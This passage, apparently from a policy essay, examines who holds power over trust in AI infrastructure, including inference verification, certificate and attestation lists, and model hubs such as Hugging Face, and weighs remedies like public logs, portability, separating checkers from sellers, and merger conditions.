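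Someone also has to run the referee or the panel. In Wang and colleagues' design, a scheduler can't rig the random draw undetected and loses its deposit if it tries, but every intermediate result still passes through it on the way between hosts. Validators in Gaia need approval from the Gaia DAO, the organisation that governs the network, so the people who check the hosts come from a trust list. TRUST keeps its records on a permissioned blockchain, which only approved participants can run. Arun and colleagues would like a program on a public blockchain to act as referee, which would remove the operator. But Ethereum has no built-in support for the arithmetic that AI models use, so someone would have to write that code, and everyone else would depend on it.

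Code needs changes, and whoever holds the keys for changing it can change the rules, including the limits on acceptable deviation. If Wang and colleagues had set one of their limits at 0.02 instead of 0.05, the share of honest runs wrongly flagged would have risen from 1.9% to 5.2%. Most of the additional errors would probably affect people with unusual hardware, whose rounding differs most from everyone else's. A network could give up the power to change its code, but then nobody could adjust the limits when a new GPU came out.

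Finally, these networks often give more weight to larger deposits, as proof of stake does, so the dishonest third in the example above could be one owner instead of hundreds of people. An owner with a third of the deposits would have the same 21% chance of controlling a five-member panel.

Bittensor, a live network divided into "subnets" that each pay for a different kind of AI work, shows this kind of concentration. In a 2025 study of the 64 subnets then active, Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun found that both stake and rewards were considerably concentrated, and that rewards depended far more on stake than on the quality of the work. They proposed capping the largest stakes, but a cap would help only if large owners couldn't split their stake among several accounts. This brings back the problem of telling whether accounts belong to different people.

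### Where the trusted party does disappear

Whether a server ran particular weights on a particular question has been a vouched claim, resting on the word of the host or a chipmaker. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer check the claim on a laptop without a list of approved hosts or chips, and nobody can stop an unknown host from producing a valid proof. For this claim, that disproves the strong form of the thesis, which holds that strangers can't establish a vouched claim unless some party has the power to shut others out. The proofs already work on small models but are still too expensive for larger ones, though the expense has been falling.

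Refereed delegation comes close to removing the need for a trusted party, with much less computation. A developer who picks two hosts and acts as referee needs no outside authority, as long as one of the hosts is honest. The developer can also replace either host at any time. Checking only some of the answers may be enough to deter cheating. If the developer sends one question in 20 to a second host, and the first host can't tell which, a host that cheats on 100 answers has a 99.4% chance of being caught.

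The developer still has to rely on Moonshot to learn which weights are K3's, since Moonshot decides what to call K3. But the developer only has to get one hash right, once. They can compare the hash on Moonshot's website with those on several hubs, keep it for as long as they use the model, and check every later answer from any host against it.

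## How does power shift, and what holds the new authorities to account?

Proofs may one day let developers do without lists of approved hosts. But proofs can't establish who a publisher is or which certificate authorities (CAs) are careful, so someone will still keep lists of trusted publishers and CAs. The table compares five systems by what the list-keepers can refuse and how hard it is to stop relying on them.

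| System | Who keeps the list | What they can refuse | Notice and appeal | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificates | Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla | Any CA, and so every new certificate it signs | Google's recent removals came with public reasons and two to five months' notice. Google has the last word, except that EU supervisors can review the rejection of a "qualified" certificate. | A website can easily change CAs. A CA that loses one major browser loses most of its website business. |
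| Secure Boot | Microsoft, on almost every PC | A signature for the loader that starts Linux | A public security review comes before signing, and Microsoft makes the decision. | A PC owner can add keys or switch the check off. A Linux distributor would lose the users who won't. |
| AI-chip attestation | NVIDIA for its GPUs, Intel and AMD for their processors | A chip's certificate, or approval of its firmware | Each maker judges its own chips, and no other company can issue a replacement certificate. | The price of different hardware |
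| Model hub | Hugging Face | Hosting, the verified mark, a good place in the rankings | Staff debated one removal in public and carried out others without public discussion. | Low for downloaders and large laboratories, high for small publishers |
| Agent registries | The MCP registry for tools, Cloudflare for agents that visit websites | A listing, or recognition as a known agent | Operators apply to Cloudflare, and each website owner can overrule it. | Low for a tool, which can appear in several registries. High for an agent that many websites block. |

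The people who rely on a list can usually leave it more easily than the people on it can. A PC owner can install other keys, and a developer can download K3 from another site. But a CA can't make a website's visitors change browsers, and a small publisher can't make Hugging Face's users look elsewhere. AI chips are the exception, because the customer who needs the certificate has already bought the hardware.

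### What list-keepers gain

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, studied what happens when a worldwide network depends on a few hubs. Whoever controls a hub can shut others out (the chokepoint effect) and watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). They were writing about governments, but Nottingham applies both of their terms to any party that others can't avoid.

A model hub can limit a model's reach without banning it completely. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, describe how a hub can switch off a model's online demo, disable one-click deployment, require a login, admit only people on an approved list, or push the model down the rankings.

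Hugging Face tried to choose among these measures in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Kilcher had already used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, first suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the demo and one-click deployment. Staff eventually blocked all access because they couldn't find a form of gating that would restrict the model to research.

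List-keepers also learn a lot about the people and systems that use their services. NVIDIA's verification service collects IP addresses and the identity of each GPU, Hugging Face can see who downloads what, and Cloudflare can follow an agent's behaviour across a large part of the web.

Whoever controls the list can also set rules for people who never agreed to them. Operators of chat servers found this out when Google's browser policy led Let's Encrypt to change its certificates. Nottingham counts this among the harms of centralization, because people can no longer try something new with only the agreement of those they communicate with.

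Charging for a place on the list seems to matter less so far. NVIDIA has usage-based prices for checking its GPUs, but Hugging Face's public hub is free. A regulator that looked only at prices would therefore miss most of the power described in the table.

Nottingham's list has six harms. Three correspond to these powers: an imbalance of power, limits on innovation, and constraints on competition. The other three can occur even if the list-keeper behaves perfectly:

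- **Reduced availability.** When one provider fails, many people lose service at once. If NVIDIA's verification service is down, Intel's can't issue a verdict on a server with NVIDIA GPUs.
- **Monoculture.** A small flaw spreads everywhere. PCs went on accepting 11 flawed Linux loaders for years because nearly all of them relied on Microsoft's signature.
- **Self-reinforcement.** The provider's data helps it improve, and rivals can't get the same data. Cloudflare knows how an agent has behaved on millions of sites, and a newcomer doesn't.

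Nottingham adds that none of these harms is certain. For example, a large provider may fail less often than a small one, although each failure affects more people.

### When a government can direct the list-keeper

SWIFT, the network that banks use to send one another payment instructions, shows how a government can acquire these powers. In the 1970s the New York bank now called Citibank built its own messaging system. Rival banks in Europe and the United States feared depending on it, so they set up SWIFT as a cooperative headquartered near Brussels. By 2016 SWIFT served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

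The banks had avoided depending on a competitor, but governments could now watch or stop payments by going to one organisation, SWIFT. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist funding after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with EU sanctions.

According to Farrell and Newman, a government needs two things to use a hub in this way: legal authority over it and domestic institutions able to use that authority. In 2019, they judged that the United States could make internet companies hand over data (the panopticon effect) but had no institution for cutting other countries off (the chokepoint effect). Europe's privacy laws limit how much data internet providers can collect or keep, which also limits what European governments can learn from them.

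Nearly all the list-keepers in the table are American companies, so the United States meets the condition of legal authority. It also has suitable institutions for AI hardware, since it already uses export licences to control where American companies can sell advanced chips. If Washington ordered NVIDIA to stop vouching for GPUs in a particular country, the machines would keep running, but customers who insisted on attestation would have to reject them. None of the cases shows this happening. Doing the same with open-weight models would be harder, because nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded.

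A hub may also give way to political pressure without a formal order. Gorwa and Veale describe requests to take down satirical models that imitated the singing voice of China's president, Xi Jinping. Hugging Face removed the models and the pages where users could have discussed the decision. The justification was a loosely worded licence on the software used to make the models. Anyone who dislikes a model can search its licence for a similar excuse, so Gorwa and Veale doubt that a hub should enforce whatever licence an uploader attaches.

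### What users and the public gain

Concentrated authority also allows somebody to act quickly. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of the forged Google certificate becoming public. By contrast, nobody had the authority to stop the flood of bogus signatures on PGP's keyservers.

Some designers regard the lack of such authority as an advantage. Shoggoth, a model marketplace launched in 2023, uses peer-to-peer technology to make models hard to remove. This protects models for political satire from censors, but it also protects models built to make sexual images of real people without their consent, since a site that can remove one kind can also remove the other.

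Schneider (2019), a media scholar, makes a broader case for central institutions in *Decentralization*. The public has limited attention for oversight, and a central institution gives it something to watch. Such an institution can also be strong enough to challenge less accountable groups. Schneider suggests that the US Federal Reserve, for all its flaws, has features that make it more answerable to the common good than Bitcoin's miners are.

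NVIDIA's bid for Hugging Face supports the point about attention. Because one company was buying another, the US Justice Department could ask who would control the distribution of AI models. If people shared models only through thousands of private servers, a few large operators might gain as much influence without any single event to prompt an inquiry. But being visible only makes a company more accountable if somebody has the authority to question it. Before the sale, Hugging Face's users could complain about its rankings but couldn't make the company explain them.

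### When decentralizing moves the power

Removing the centre, an obvious response, often moves control elsewhere, as Nottingham warns. Nottingham came to this view reluctantly. In *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralisation?*, Nottingham (2023) recalls starting the project optimistic that technical standards could make a difference, then concluding that it was unrealistic to expect them to control centralization.

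Federation, in which many independent providers run one service together, is the most familiar alternative. Anyone may run an email server, but spam defences have made this so laborious that most people leave it to a large provider. Each provider also decides what counts as spam. If a large provider rejects mail from a small one, the small one's users can't reach many people and have little recourse. Providers can also choose not to federate. The chat standard XMPP lets people on different services talk to one another, but many of the largest services built on it don't allow this.

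Distributed consensus, the method behind Bitcoin, can let many participants run a system together, but it doesn't spread the work of designing the rules or writing the software. When Ethereum replaced proof of work with proof of stake, its community had to coordinate the change. Nottingham counts that coordination as a form of centralization, though most people thought it benign.

Schneider gives the earlier example of the DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum. In 2016 a hacker exploited a bug in the fund and took millions of dollars' worth of Ethereum's currency. Ethereum's users agreed to a change that in effect reversed the theft, largely because of the personal authority of its founder, Vitalik Buterin.

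A third option is a body that represents everyone affected. Nottingham cites ICANN, which oversees internet names, and the CA/Browser Forum. These bodies are hard to set up, suit only narrow functions, and can fall under the control of the businesses they are supposed to govern. They can also lack the final say. In 2019 most of the Forum's CAs voted against shorter certificate lifetimes, but Apple imposed them anyway. The CAs couldn't control the outcome because the power to refuse certificates lay outside the Forum.

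Schneider finds the same pattern in software. Git, a program for tracking changes to code, lets every programmer keep a full copy of a project, yet most programmers use it through one company's site, GitHub. Schneider calls recentralization an illusion, because in many cases the centre had only moved while people were talking about decentralization. Schneider offers no theory of why the pattern occurs. Because the examples are well-known cases that Schneider chose rather than a sample, they show that the pattern is common, but not how common.

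The new authorities do not always have as much power as the old ones. Lee and colleagues found that running models at home moved control from cloud companies to chip makers, the model hub and the maintainers of llama.cpp. But a cloud company can read every question a customer asks, while the maintainers only influence which models run well on which machines. Someone who runs a model offline gains privacy, even though the tools still depend on a small group.

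### Putting decisions on the record

Public logs have worked better than any other remedy in these cases. They let Google find certificates that a CA shouldn't have issued, and let Chrome drop a CA without breaking the websites that already use its certificates. Apple applied the idea to itself by promising that its devices would send data only to servers running software listed in a public log.

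The web's certificate logs, however, record what CAs do but not what browser makers decide. They would have shown a forged certificate in Entrust's name, but they can't show whether Google treats a small CA more harshly than a large one. Hugging Face had a similar gap when Gorwa and Veale studied it. Its policy allowed it to limit a model's visibility, but it didn't publish these decisions by default, so outsiders couldn't tell how often it made them.

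The EU's Digital Services Act addresses part of this problem by requiring hosting services to give uploaders reasons when they remove or demote something for breaking the law or the site's rules. Online platforms, except those run by small companies, must also send these reasons to the European Commission's public database, where outsiders can look for patterns. The duty does not cover the ordinary ranking of models.

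Gorwa and Veale recommend standard "evidence packs", which would specify what someone must submit to show that a model is harmful. They also want appeals, a right for uploaders to answer a complaint, and outside experts to help with the analysis. Hubs need this help because judging a model can take scientific work and some hubs have few staff. Civitai, a popular site for image models, reportedly had fewer than ten employees.

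Elinor Ostrom's research on shared resources offers a way to judge such arrangements. She found eight principles that communities tended to follow when they had managed fisheries, forests or irrigation systems for generations, and Garrido-Merchán restates them for AI. Google's root programme follows some of them. Monitoring is close and much of it is public, and penalties have become more gradual, since a removed CA's existing certificates now keep working until they expire. But most people affected by the rules can't take part in changing them, and nobody outside Google offers a quick, cheap way to settle a dispute. Ostrom's communities were small enough for members to know one another, so a system with millions of strangers may not be able to fully copy them.

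### Making it easier to leave

Nottingham regards the ability to switch providers as a core check on centralization. Having several lists helps with this only if an applicant needs just one of them. Suppose there are four lists, each of which wrongly refuses 5% of honest applicants, and their mistakes are independent:

| | Chance that an honest applicant is shut out | Chance that a dishonest applicant gets in, if each list wrongly admits 5% |
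|---|---|---|
| Applicant needs all four lists | 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% | 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000 |
| Applicant needs any one list | 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000 | 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% |

A CA needs the trust of all the major browsers, so it is in the top row. A website needs a certificate from only one CA, so it is in the bottom row, and its visitors' security depends on the most careless CA. Adding lists therefore moves risk between honest applicants and the public. Several interchangeable lists make sense for rankings of models or registries of tools, where users can recover from a bad entry, but they are dangerous for certificates that let someone impersonate a bank. Real lists often copy one another, so the differences are smaller than in the table.

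Portability, the ability to take something to another provider, has worked well for customers of certificate authorities. Websites that used Symantec or Entrust moved to other authorities, but portability didn't help Symantec or Entrust, because a certificate authority can't take its trusted status elsewhere. Hashes and signatures also make model files portable, but a publisher can't take its Hugging Face verified mark to another platform.

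Tools need people to maintain them as well as a licence that allows copying. Nottingham notes that users can be locked in even to open-source projects if maintaining a separate version costs too much. Lee and colleagues propose steady public funding for the tools that run open models, compatibility rules, and studies of how much the tools depend on one company's file formats. Funding would address the main obstacle to a separate version of llama.cpp, though whoever awarded the money would then influence the project.

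PC owners can replace Microsoft's Secure Boot keys, and although few do, the option limits how far Microsoft could go against their wishes. But a hosting company could use the same power over attestation reports to deceive its customers. The right to override should therefore depend on whether the person checking the machine or the person being checked is in the weaker position, which a chip cannot detect.

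Nottingham suggests that a third party should be added to a connection only when one of the two sides actively chooses it, and that it should see and control no more than its job requires. Hugging Face's default loading path breaks the first rule because it connects programmers to the hub without their choosing it. NVIDIA's verification service comes close to breaking the second by collecting a GPU's unique identity along with the customer's IP address, although it may need the identity to check whether the chip's certificate is still valid.

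### Separating the checker from the seller

The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat is the strongest evidence for any remedy here because it assigned factories at random. However, separation was only one of the four changes that reduced false reports.

Several of the companies that do the checking in AI are also sellers. Moonshot grades companies that compete with it to host its models, NVIDIA issues verdicts on its own GPUs, and Google sets rules for its own certificate authority.

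Moonshot's conflict of interest would be the easiest to remove. The weights are public, so an independent laboratory could test hosts against the published model. NVIDIA's would be harder to remove. Another company could run the service that issues verdicts, but it would still need NVIDIA's certificates and list of approved firmware. Moving the service would stop NVIDIA from seeing which customers check their machines, but NVIDIA could still refuse a chip.

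### Merger conditions and public regulators

A merger gives regulators and courts a rare chance to impose conditions before a list changes hands. NVIDIA has promised to keep Hugging Face open, and the Justice Department or a court could make that promise binding. Useful conditions would have to cover more than exclusion. They could bar NVIDIA's sales staff from seeing download records, require the company to publish how the hub ranks models, and provide for an outside monitor to compare how long llama.cpp's maintainers take to review code for NVIDIA's chips and for rival chips.

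Companies can avoid merger review by not merging. Stan reports that the department was also examining whether NVIDIA had structured a $20 billion deal with Groq, another chip company, to avoid review. NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives instead of buying the company. Merger review also would not have applied to Google's root store or Microsoft's signing keys, because neither company became a list-keeper through an acquisition.

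Regulators can act even when there is no merger to review. SWIFT had refused to admit La Poste, the French post office, on the grounds that it wasn't a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission concluded that SWIFT had a monopoly and secured a promise to change its membership rules. This ended the exclusion, but more institutions then joined, which made the network even harder to avoid. A rule that kept Hugging Face open to everyone could also make it harder to avoid.

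The main objection to public regulators is that they are gatekeepers too. A state that licenses verifiers keeps a trust list, and people can't leave a country as easily as they can change browsers. The SEC's list of approved credit-rating agencies didn't prevent three of them from dominating the market, and Europe's rules on website certificates raised fears that governments would choose CAs. Regulators also have aims of their own. Stan reports that when the Justice Department declined to comment on Hugging Face, it added that it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI.

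The objection is stronger against a regulator that decides who may be a verifier than against one that only reviews a private list-keeper's decisions. The Commission didn't choose SWIFT's members, and Europe's Article 45a lets browser makers act first and answer to the regulator afterwards, though it also makes careless CAs harder to remove.
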